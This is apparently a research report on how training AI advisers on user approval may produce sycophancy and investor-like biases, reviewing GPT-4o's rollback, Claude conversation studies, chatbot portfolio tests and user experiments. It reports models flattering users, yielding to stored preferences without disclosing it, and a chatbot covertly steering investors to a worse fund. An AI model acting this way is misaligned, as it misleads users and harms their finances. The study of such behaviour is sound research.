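OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's personality or honesty, even when user trials look good. It also said it would take its testers' impressions more seriously and let some volunteers try new versions early.

OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but neither post promised to stop training on ratings. The change should help when users regret an answer within days or weeks. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a client who doesn't know a cheaper fund exists may stay satisfied until retirement.

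Later reporting suggests that user preferences had shaped GPT-4o well beyond the thumbs signal in one update. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, attributes much of the model's popularity to training on the side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. People at the company called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way did not do much better on internal tests of science or reasoning. The article adds that Altman mentioned such user signals in a later memo, so the company seems to have remained interested in them after the April episode.

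OpenAI still had commercial reasons to please users. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which agreed with users less readily and pushed back against delusions. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

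When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that its fans protested, partly because the newer model had a colder personality. People evidently want very different amounts of agreement, and an average rating hides those differences.

### Risky conversations with Claude

Besides studying the user ratings described in the first section, Sharma and colleagues ran automated classifiers on 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, whether or not the user had rated them. Serious risks were rare. About 1 conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports rates of 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

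Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 1% of conversations about business and finance, compared with 8% or more of those about relationships and lifestyle. This is only mildly reassuring about investment advice, because the classifiers checked for signs such as the assistant endorsing dubious beliefs or the user handing over important decisions. They would probably have missed a politely worded recommendation of an overpriced fund.

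The separate set contained 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% of them had a thumbs-up. Risky conversations had a higher thumbs-up rate, and this was consistent across subjects.

Some of the difference may be due to timing. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and risky conversations became more common over roughly the same period. Risky conversations would therefore have had a higher thumbs-up rate than the average for the whole period even if users did not prefer them. Timing alone could produce a gap of up to about 4 percentage points, since no month's rate was above 83.7%.

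The low ratings from users who had acted against their own values are also less informative than they look. The classifier recognised these cases partly from expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice tend to rate it badly. The high ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs do not have this problem.

Sharma and colleagues then examined whether selecting answers with a reward model would make risky ones more common. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant to give a risky answer, and kept the 360 that most often did. For each, they generated 32 answers and applied best-of-N selection, using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not change the proportion of risky answers much.

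This reward model did not favor risky answers as strongly as raw ratings might suggest, but it did not discourage them either. The result would fit OpenAI's explanation that other reward signals had limited the influence of users' ratings. The evidence is fairly weak, however, because the conversations were artificial and the model that judged the answers sometimes gave different verdicts on seemingly equivalent ones.

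### Whether people want to defer

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may also be high because people truly want to defer to an assistant. One of their test conversations makes this plausible. A tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due that afternoon asks the assistant to decide what they should do. One answer tells them to eat at once and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The reward model scored the first answer higher. The researchers count that answer as the risky one, though it is hard to see what harm it would do.

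Many investors have good reason to defer to an adviser, as the clients of Vanguard's robo-adviser did. If a client says "just tell me what to buy" and the model recommends a cheap, diversified fund, the client is right to give it a thumbs-up.

But users' wish to defer to the assistant does not explain the most common way Claude risked distorting their beliefs, which was to endorse what they already thought. In those conversations, the assistant deferred to the user. Both explanations probably apply to some of the ratings, and a developer can't tell from a thumbs-up which one applies to a given conversation.

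The distinction also affects what a better adviser would do. Sharma and colleagues consider an assistant safer when it encourages users to rely on their own judgement and values. That makes sense when someone asks whether to leave a partner. But an investor determined to hold a losing share until it recovers is already relying on their own judgement, and an adviser who disagreed would serve them better.

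### What happened to the people who gave the ratings

None of these projects measured how the people who gave the ratings fared in the long run. Meta checked whether new users were still active in their second week, and OpenAI tracked whether people came back each day. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time, so they could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it.

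Return visits are a poor measure of whether users benefited. Users were more likely to come back to the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely or unhappy people may use it more, but it makes heavy use a doubtful sign of success. In an experiment described later in this report, which measured satisfaction and benefit separately, satisfaction rose while users became worse off.

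A bank or broker could study long-run outcomes more easily than Meta or OpenAI because it has its clients' account records as well as their ratings. It could randomly assign clients to a model trained with or without those ratings, then compare the fees the two groups pay and how concentrated their portfolios become. Differences could appear within months, long before anyone knew how the investments had turned out.

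## Whether language models recommend what biased investors would choose

No published study has tested an AI investment adviser trained on its own clients' ratings, but several teams have asked general chatbots for investment advice and compared the answers with an independent standard. The chatbots tend to name large, popular American companies when asked which investments to buy, much as an ordinary investor might. When asked for help with a financial plan, they mostly recommend saving more and buying diversified funds, which would improve on what many people do now.

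### Requests for investments to buy

Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how an investor should invest $10,000. The investor was 15, 30 or 50 years old and willing to take few, some or many risks, and each chatbot answered each of the nine versions ten times. The prompt asked for a table with the name, ticker symbol and amount of each investment. The researchers compared the resulting 270 portfolios with a low-cost Vanguard global stock fund.

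| | Chatbots' portfolios | World share fund |
|---|---|---|
| American shares | over 93% | 59% |
| The three most heavily traded shares | up to 27.9% | 9% |
| Actively managed funds and single shares | over 51% | 0% |

The recommended funds also charged more than the Vanguard fund. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers tested later, had similar faults.

The world fund is a strict benchmark for American shares, since even clients of Vanguard's robo-adviser ended up with only 31% of their fund money in international funds. The second row measures how much people had traded a share in the previous three months, whether or not its price had risen. Winder and colleagues treat this as a measure of trend chasing, but it is better evidence that chatbots favour popular shares than that they chase returns.

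Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, provide more direct evidence of return chasing. They collected stock recommendations from several models every day and found that the portfolios were undiversified and tilted towards large companies and shares that had recently risen. The models mainly recommended companies with heavy media coverage. These portfolios did not earn significantly more than their characteristics would predict, so the lack of diversification brought no clear reward. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) also reports a consistent preference for certain products, including Apple and Microsoft shares, which persisted when the researchers used prompts to try to correct it.

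Other prompt corrections have worked better. When Winder and colleagues told ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification and active management, the share of money in heavily traded stocks fell to about the world fund's level, and the American share fell to about 80%. ChatGPT could evidently produce a better portfolio than its default one, but a client has to know about these mistakes to ask for advice that avoids them. A narrower request to pay no management fees did not significantly reduce them.

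### Requests for a financial plan

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used messages in which about 1,000 American adults described their finances and asked how much to spend and how to invest. They sent these messages to GPT-5.2, and to Gemini 3 Flash as a check, then simulated 1,000 people who followed the advice every year from age 22 to 89. For each simulated year, they picked a message from someone of similar age, income and employment status and replaced its figures with the simulated person's own.

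The researchers compared the results with what the survey respondents actually did, and with an economic model that calculates the best saving and investment choices over a lifetime. Over 99% of the simulated people owned shares at some point, whereas a third of the respondents owned none. The simulated people held about 65% of their savings in shares on average, and less after age 45, in line with the theory. Those who owned individual shares usually had only 2–3% of their wealth in them. The advice also covered things people had not asked about. For example, 83% of answers discussed keeping money readily available, mostly as an emergency fund, although only 6% of people had mentioned it.

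The advice adapted less well to events. After losing a job, the simulated people cut their spending by about half even when they had plenty of savings. They also hardly rebalanced. When a rising market increased the proportion of shares in their portfolios, the next year's advice left nearly all of that increase in place, whereas an earlier study found that real investors reverse about half. Choukhmane and colleagues think this is because the models mostly gave advice about new savings. A detailed prompt written by the researchers improved the spending advice but made no difference to rebalancing.

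Choukhmane and colleagues raise the concern that chatbots might validate people's biases to keep them engaged, and their results are reassuring on this point. But most of the messages gave the models little to validate. Only 1.5% of people mentioned individual shares, and nobody could argue with the advice because each message got a single answer.

The quality of the advice depended on who was asking. Compared with messages written by men, those written by women led to portfolios with 3.5 percentage points less in risky assets and to about 4% less wealth at age 60. To find out why, the researchers took messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". About two-thirds of the difference in this test came from what men and women had written, and one-third from the label. People with low financial literacy were also advised to hold less in risky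 assets. A model's advice can therefore reflect a client's caution or lack of knowledge even if the model was never trained on that client's ratings.

Other studies of whole portfolios are also fairly favourable. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025) asked 32 models to advise 64 fictional investors who differed in risk preferences, home country, gender, experience and interest in sustainability. The portfolios were generally suitable, and their past performance matched that of professionally managed ones. The researchers found no gender discrimination but did find signs of home bias, the tendency to invest too much in one's own country. GPT-4 had shown the same bias in an earlier study, *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, 2023).

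Home bias may depend on how researchers describe the client. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* put the same portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, each in its own language, and found nearly uniform advice, although the explanations mentioned local conditions. The advice varied more by model than by country. The models also did not account for the household's other assets and debts when the prompt stated them, which is much the same weakness as that of a robo-adviser with a short questionnaire.

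### Too much caution

Some models recommend too little risk, a mistake few return chasers would make. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared language models with 190 professional advisers to wealthy clients in Western Europe. The advisers and models read the same ten descriptions of fictional clients and, for each client, chose one of seven portfolios ranging from very safe to very risky.

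The published version covers nine models, most of which chose safer portfolios than the advisers and responded less to differences between clients, according to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026). The researchers estimate that over 20 years £100,000 would grow to about £230,700 under the average adviser's recommendation, but to only £189,100 under the most cautious model's. The safer portfolios were hardly less volatile in the long run.

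These figures leave out the adviser's fee. With a typical fee of 1% a year, the adviser's client would end up with £190,300, almost the same as the client of the most cautious model. The advisers are also an imperfect standard, because those who held riskier portfolios themselves were more likely to recommend the riskiest ones. Some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers did, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers' overall mix of recommendations.

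### Why the studies disagree

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked for different things. A model asked for a table of ticker symbols can hardly recommend paying off a credit card, and asking for stock picks is almost asking for an undiversified portfolio. Baeckström and Matkovskyy's models had to choose among seven ready-made portfolios, so they could get the level of risk wrong but could not put all the money into a single stock such as Apple. People who asked Choukhmane and colleagues' models for general help could be advised to start with an emergency fund.

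The models also differ in age. ChatGPT 3.5 was old when Winder and colleagues published their results, and newer models may not share some of its faults. But Carlin and colleagues' 2026 study still found undiversified picks, which suggests that what the client asks for matters too. Researchers could separate the two explanations by describing the same client to one model several times and changing only whether the client asks for stocks, a portfolio or a plan.

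If the request does matter, the clients who most need good advice may be the least likely to get it, because an investor who chases returns is more likely to ask which shares will do well this year than how to plan for retirement.

### When the user disagrees

In most of these studies the client accepts the first answer. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the user pushes back. It used FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial reports, such as how long Amazon took to pay its suppliers in 2017.

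After the model answered, the user said it was wrong and asked it to try again. In some versions, the user also proposed a different, incorrect answer. In others, the model received information about the user's preferences that pointed away from the correct answer. The researchers put this information in the prompt or had a memory tool return it, as if it had been stored earlier. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from four of the eight models.

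| Model | No pressure | User objects | User proposes wrong answer | Preferences in prompt | Preferences in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 72% | 66% | 32% | 33% |

Open disagreement from users lowered most models' accuracy only a little. GPT-5.2 even improved, perhaps because users objected to wrong answers as well as right ones, which let it correct its mistakes. Background information about the user lowered accuracy much more. When the models instead received harmless preferences, such as a liking for brief answers, accuracy stayed between 80% and 85%, so extra text alone does not explain the drop.

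The models often did not mention that the user's preferences had affected their answers. In a second test, where models had to find the information themselves, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 65% to 54% when the preferences came from memory, and it never mentioned their influence. When another model filtered out biased preferences, accuracy on FinanceBench recovered, but only to between 58% and 71%.

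The results probably overstate how sycophantic the models were. Another model had written the preferences to lead the assistant away from the right answer, and some of them look like legitimate instructions. In the Amazon example, the user's team calculates the figure with a simpler formula. An assistant that uses this formula is marked wrong, even though it may be doing what the user wants. The questions also have definite answers, while a client's plan to hold a losing share usually involves a judgement about the future.

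Still, memory seems risky for an advice model. If a client says once that technology shares always recover, the system could keep bringing this up for years.

Clients' enthusiasm seems to matter less when an investment is plainly bad. Powdthavee (2026) ran 3,360 conversations with seven models about legitimate, high-risk and fraudulent investments. The models warned about fraud no less often when investors were already keen, and they never endorsed a fraudulent investment. People without financial training who played the adviser endorsed 13–14% of the fraudulent investments. But a fund that charges too much is legal and ordinary, so a model that reliably warns about fraud may still recommend it.

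### Where a model's biases come from

A model might recommend Apple because its training text contains a lot of praise for Apple, because annotators liked such answers, because clients rewarded them, or because of the prompt. The portfolio studies above tested finished models, and the portfolio looks the same in each case, so these studies can show that a bias exists but mostly not where it came from. Winder and colleagues, for instance, attribute the bias to the training data but did not test this explanation.

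The prompt's influence is the easiest to establish, because researchers can change the prompt without changing the model. The random gender labels and ChatGPT's better portfolios after a warning about common mistakes both show this influence clearly. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gave models the results of different human experiments, or different scientific papers, on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The models' willingness to accept gambles varied with what they were shown, so their apparent loss aversion was at least partly imitation of that material.

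There is also good evidence that gaps in training text can bias a forecast. The website Boing Boing describes a study by Charles Wang of Harvard Business School in which ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek assessed about 5,000 Chinese companies. ChatGPT's price forecasts were 12.5% higher than DeepSeek's, and its errors were 13% larger. The investment research site Alpha Architect reports that the gap disappeared when the prompt included Chinese news that American media had barely covered. This points to missing information as the cause of the gap, since adding news to a prompt does not change what the model learned from raters.

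Human-written text may also explain why models sometimes copy investors' mistakes. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models trading in a simulated market showed the disposition effect, even after the analysis controlled for their price forecasts. But models can often reason correctly about the same mistake. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on scenarios about the disposition effect, including some where selling a losing share was best for tax reasons. The models passed between 65% and 88% of the time. A model that sells winners too early when trading may therefore still give a client sound advice about losers.

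In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) made the most careful attempt to separate the effects of pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, from those of later training. They took two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of examples that teach a model to follow instructions. They trained each model on each set three times, with different random settings, and measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models.

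Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models later trained on the same examples, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from the examples. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well the models fell into groups, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10, by examples 0.03 and at random 0.01. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

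A score of 0.10 is still low, so pretraining is far from the whole explanation. Later training could also change a bias a great deal. One measure of how much a believable conclusion sways a model's judgement of an argument rose from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 after its original instruction training, but fell from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo. The study gives a reason to expect biases to survive later training. Most importantly for client feedback, however, the models learned from examples of what to write rather than from ratings, so the study does not test whether approval can add new biases.

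### Before and after later training

A few studies compare models at different stages of training. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) took Mistral 7B, an open model with little training in how to behave, and trained it further on data meant to make it harmless, helpful and honest. The original model mostly described itself as risk-neutral. After training on all three qualities, it gave a risk-averse answer 98% of the time.

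The trained model also invested less in a gamble with an equal chance of doubling the stake or losing it. That gamble gains nothing on average, so turning it down is not a mistake. More worryingly, the model moved money from a fund tracking the S&P 500 into US government bonds. Telling it to enjoy risk did not easily reverse the change.

This is one plausible explanation for the caution that Baeckström and Matkovskyy found, though they did not test it. It also means that later training can alter investment advice even when the training has little to do with investing. But the data did not come from clients, and the bias it produced is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from investors who chase returns.

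*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compares pretrained models, models trained to follow instructions, and models that had also been through RLHF. Only the models trained to follow instructions without RLHF made choices that fitted standard economic theories of risk. This suggests that RLHF can make a model's attitude to risk less consistent, but does not show that RLHF gives the model the raters' attitude.

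Comparisons between commercial models are harder to interpret. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Claude 3 Haiku gave human-like answers to three of six questions and the older Claude 2 did so for only one, but Anthropic had changed much more than the raters between the two models. *Are LLMs Rational Investors?* (2025) tested 23 models and found stronger biases in those specialised for finance. These models may have learned the biases from financial text, or their developers may have started from weaker models.

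The evidence therefore suggests that models pick up some investor biases from human text and that the prompt strongly influences what they recommend. It also shows that later training can change a model's attitude to risk. No one has yet tested whether training on clients' ratings makes a model share the clients' investment mistakes.

### The missing experiment

To test whether language models recommend what biased investors would choose, researchers would train two copies of the same model, one on clients' ratings and the other on experts' ratings, and compare their advice. The starting model should be able to follow instructions but should not have been through RLHF, so that earlier raters have not shaped it. Real investors would write the questions, and clients and experts would rate the same pairs of answers. Both copies would be trained with the same number of ratings and the same optimisation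 pressure.

The clients should rate answers to their own questions. A third copy, trained on the ratings of other ordinary investors, would help separate the effect of clients' personal stake in the answer from the effect of a general lack of expertise. A fourth copy, trained on randomly shuffled ratings, would show any change caused by the training process itself.

The researchers would then test every copy, and the starting model, on each bias separately:

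| Bias | Test |
|---|---|
| Neglect of fees | Two funds track the same index, and one costs more |
| Return chasing | The same fund appears with a good or a bad recent year |
| Disposition effect | The client bought the same share above or below today's price |
| Underdiversification | The client's savings are all in their employer's shares |
| Excessive trading | The client has a diversified portfolio and wants a new idea every week |

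Each test needs one version in which the client expresses no opinion and two in which clients express opposite opinions, to distinguish sycophancy from a bias that affects the advice every client gets.

Without results for the starting model, comparing a model trained on clients' ratings with one trained on experts' ratings can't show how much the clients' ratings made the advice worse and how much the experts' ratings improved it. Suppose the starting model tells clients to keep a losing share in 30% of cases where selling would be better, and this figure rises to 45% after training on clients' ratings and falls to 20% after training on experts'. The two trained models differ by 25 percentage points, of which 15 come from the clients' ratings and 10 from the experts'.

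The researchers should judge advice by directly measuring fees, concentration and purchases of dominated products, rather than by relying on experts' opinions. Experts can be biased too, like the Canadian advisers who made the same mistakes as their clients when investing their own money.

The tests would be cheap, since about 360 conversations per model would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 40%. But the researchers would have to train each copy several times, because Itzhak and colleagues found that some biases varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their random settings. The experts' time would probably be the largest expense.

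The researchers should also repeat the training at several levels of optimisation pressure. The results may well differ between biases, and training on clients' ratings might even improve the advice on fees.

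## How clients of AI advisers rate the advice, choose and fare

Nobody has run this experiment yet, but researchers have studied how people respond to existing AI advisers. Some asked people to rate the advice, others recorded what people chose after hearing it, and an economist at New York University tracked what investors bought with their own money. People struggled to tell better advice from worse, and a chatbot could persuade many of them to make a bad choice. But investors who started asking a chatbot about their portfolios became better diversified, because it mostly recommended funds.

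### A cheerful adviser and a careful one

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of an adviser that ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model. They prompted one to be extroverted, agreeable and open, with little conscientiousness or anxiety. They prompted the other to have the opposite traits and called it the conscientious version.

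The researchers recruited participants at a university and asked them to play imaginary investors, such as one who wanted steady dividends from well-established companies. The adviser first interviewed participants about what their investor wanted. Participants then discussed four companies with the adviser, one at a time, and ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored the companies by how many of the investor's three preferences each one met. Every participant tried both versions of the adviser.

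The researchers compared the participants' rankings with the expert's using Spearman's rank correlation, which for four companies is:

ρ = 1 − Σd² ÷ 10

Here d is the difference between a company's positions in the two rankings, and Σd² is the sum of the four squared differences. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0. Someone who agrees with the expert except for swapping the top two companies scores 0.8.

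Participants scored an average of 0.12 with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one. Neither adviser helped much, but participants' scores were closer to chance with the extroverted one. They were still more willing to use it, rating their willingness at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.89 for the conscientious adviser. If people had no real preference, a difference at least this large would appear in only about 1 in 200 studies (p = 0.005).

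The preference is better established than the difference in advice quality. Only 31 participants provided valid data, and a ranking of four companies is a noisy measure. If rankings vary about as much as random ones, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.15 between the two averages, and the actual difference was 0.14. The difference in willingness would probably remain statistically significant after correcting for the seven questions participants answered about each adviser.

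The paper's abstract also says that people were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser, but the evidence for this is weak. Average satisfaction was 5.58 for the extroverted adviser and 5.27 for the other, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). People felt clearly more content about relying on the extroverted adviser only when both versions had understood most of the investor's preferences.

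A second group of 29 people compared an adviser that used what it had learned in the interview with one that didn't. Their average correlation with the expert was 0.31 with the personalised adviser and 0.11 with the generic one. Their ratings of the two advisers did not clearly differ on six of the seven questions. They did notice that the personalised adviser gave them more of the financial knowledge they needed, so their ratings contained a little information about quality.

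The personalised adviser did harm when its interview captured half or less of the investor's preferences. The average correlation was then −0.23, so participants tended to rank unsuitable companies above suitable ones, compared with 0.48 when the interview captured more than half. The adviser may not be the only cause, because some participants confused basic terms such as growth and value stocks. That confusion would mislead the adviser in the interview, and might also have led participants to rank the companies badly without any advice.

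### Whether people prefer an adviser who agrees with them

Participants who play a role have no opinions of their own to defend. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, instead studied advice about personal conflicts, where people care a good deal about being right. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of them, on average.

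Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a conflict and an AI's response to it. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. Both experiments compared a model that affirmed what the user had done with one that affirmed it much less.

 The researchers assigned people to one model or the other at random.

In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated how right they were about one point higher on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the model's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An apology was probably often due, because the researchers had asked for conflicts like those in which Reddit readers blamed the person who posted, though not everyone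 who declines to apologise is worse off for it.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) seem to have found the opposite. Each of their 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of 30. In one, they divided money between a savings account and an exchange-traded fund, and received whatever their holdings were worth a year later. Others involved forecasting the stock market, estimating a tax bill or giving money to a stranger.

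Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them no chatbot, a chatbot meant to resemble ChatGPT, or a more sycophantic one instructed to help them feel confident about their leaning. After a few minutes of conversation, participants made their decision.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Suppose people who lean towards the fund put an average of $70 out of $100 into it, and people who lean towards savings put in $30. If a conversation changes those averages to $66 and $34, the gap shrinks from $40 to $32. To combine results from different decisions, they divided each gap by the standard deviation of people's choices, which measures how widely those choices vary.

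| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments that supported the person's leaning | | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between choices, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot mostly offered arguments for what people already wanted to do, yet it brought the two sides 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. People also became more accurate in decisions with a correct answer, so they weren't just drifting towards the middle. The portfolio decision has no single correct answer, so closer choices there were not necessarily better.

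People rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, though that difference could be due to chance. The underlying model mattered more. People were 5.6 points more likely to ask for the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 than if it ran on the older GPT-4o.

### Why the two studies differ

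The results on behaviour conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different comparison groups, and a sycophantic adviser can be worse than a frank one but better than none. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's main result compares a chatbot with no chatbot. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only their two chatbots, they would have concluded that sycophancy keeps people apart, since the gap was about 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic one.

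The conflict over ratings is harder to resolve, because both studies compared a more sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one. However, the studies started from different levels of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and people preferred it to a franker model. Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline chatbot was already about as sycophantic as commercial models, and people did not like a more sycophantic version any better.

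People may therefore like agreement up to roughly the level companies now provide. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this, and when they sent their opening messages to 102 other models, they found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. If they are right, training on approval would not make models ever more sycophantic, but it could keep them at a level that is comfortable for most people and harmful for a client with a bad plan.

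The subject probably matters too. Someone who describes a quarrel has a past action to defend, like a client with a losing share. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had formed their leaning a minute earlier and could drop it without embarrassment. A client who asks how to invest next month's savings is in a similar position.

Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do, and some who defended themselves in a questionnaire may have apologised later. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded decisions, most of which affected people's pay. People who will soon be paid for a good decision have a reason to value useful information over flattery. Investors have the same reason, but they wait much longer for the result.

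Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot brought people's views closer together because it gave them information, and because they expected it to take their side and discounted its support accordingly. If a chatbot usually gives three supporting arguments for every two opposing ones, an experienced user can treat an even split as a warning. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users. Clients who are new to AI may be less able to make this adjustment.

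### How far a chatbot can steer a choice

The chatbots in those experiments had no product to sell. Greubel and colleagues instructed theirs to promote one of two index funds, chosen at random, and did not tell investors about the instruction. One fund charged 2 units of the experiment's currency per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%.

Which fund was better depended on how much a person invested. Before any growth, someone who invested 100 units at a time would keep 98 × 0.91, or 89.2, in the first fund and 94 × 0.97, or 91.2, in the second. Someone who invested 30 units would keep 25.5 in the first and 23.3 in the second. The two funds leave the same amount at an investment of about 67 units. People settled on an amount before they saw the exact fees, so one fund was better for each of them whatever the index did.

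The table shows how many investors chose the better fund. In the second chatbot group, the researchers presented the chatbot as belonging to a bank and told investors that another participant, representing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice. Each human adviser was assigned a fund and earned a commission if the investor chose it.

| Source of advice | Adviser promotes better fund | Adviser promotes worse fund |
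|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from a bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person without training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The model was capable of giving good advice, since it answered correctly 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally which fund was better. Telling investors about the bank's interest made no clear difference. The chatbot was more persuasive than untrained people whichever fund it promoted, but its advantage over professionals is less certain because only 200 investors talked to a professional.

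Skill at the task gave people little protection from bad advice. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Good advice greatly helped people who invested less. Only 28.1% of them chose the better fund on their own, but between 74% and 86% did when a chatbot recommended it.

The low stakes may have made people easier to persuade. The worse fund would have cost someone who invested the full amount about 6p on average. A client choosing a fund for their retirement has more reason to check the arithmetic, although the investors who bought JPMorgan's 9% note had real money at stake and still got the worse deal.

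This experiment measures persuasive power and does not directly test what training on approval does to a model. But it suggests that if a model learned to recommend worse funds, many clients would follow it. They might resist even less than these investors did, because advice learned from clients' ratings would often match what the client already believes.

In a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Fabian Herweg, one of the researchers, argues that the objectives built into the system are what matter, and that transparency about the use of AI is not enough. In the study, the objective was an instruction in the prompt. In a model trained on approval, it would be the client's rating, and clients who can't tell which fund is worse can't rate the model lower for recommending it.

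Clients also seem ready to take investment advice from AI. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) ran three experiments with 1,176 people to test whether they distrust such advice. Greubel and colleagues report that participants were more likely to follow ChatGPT's recommendations than a financial professional's.

Clients can also bias the advice themselves. In *The Double-Edged Mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) gave 374 people a chatbot, a search engine or no source of information while they made investment decisions. People with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and to stay invested, which would help the many households that own no shares. But users could also get even an unbiased chatbot to confirm what they wanted to believe.

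### What investors bought after they started asking a chatbot

Online experiments are short and usually involve small sums. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied people investing their own savings through Mezzi, an American wealth management platform. In November 2024 Mezzi introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Baldinger could match investors' questions and the assistant's answers with the investors' later trades and holdings.

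Gupta (2026) summarises Baldinger's findings in *Your Portfolio on AI*. Gupta supervised Baldinger's doctoral research, so the summary is well informed but not independent. The data include about 70,000 question-and-answer pairs and cover the accounts that investors had linked at different banks and brokers, so they show more of a person's wealth than the single-broker records used in older studies.

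Investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their messages, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. When the investor had not named a particular stock, about 90% of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds. The models in *AI Managed Household Portfolios* produced undiversified portfolios, but the researchers had asked them for stocks. This contrast again suggests that the request strongly affects what a model recommends.

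Within ten trading days, investors acted on 36% of the answers that recommended a purchase. Some would have made the same purchase anyway, so this figure alone does not measure the assistant's influence.

Baldinger estimated that influence with staggered difference-in-differences, a method that makes use of the fact that people started using the assistant at different times. It compares the change in new users' behaviour with the change over the same months among people who were not yet using the assistant. Suppose index funds rise from 33% to 42% of new users' purchases, but only from 33% to 34.4% among the others. The assistant's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 7.6 percentage points. This example is invented, but 7.6 points is Baldinger's actual estimate, and index funds had made up about a third of purchases beforehand.

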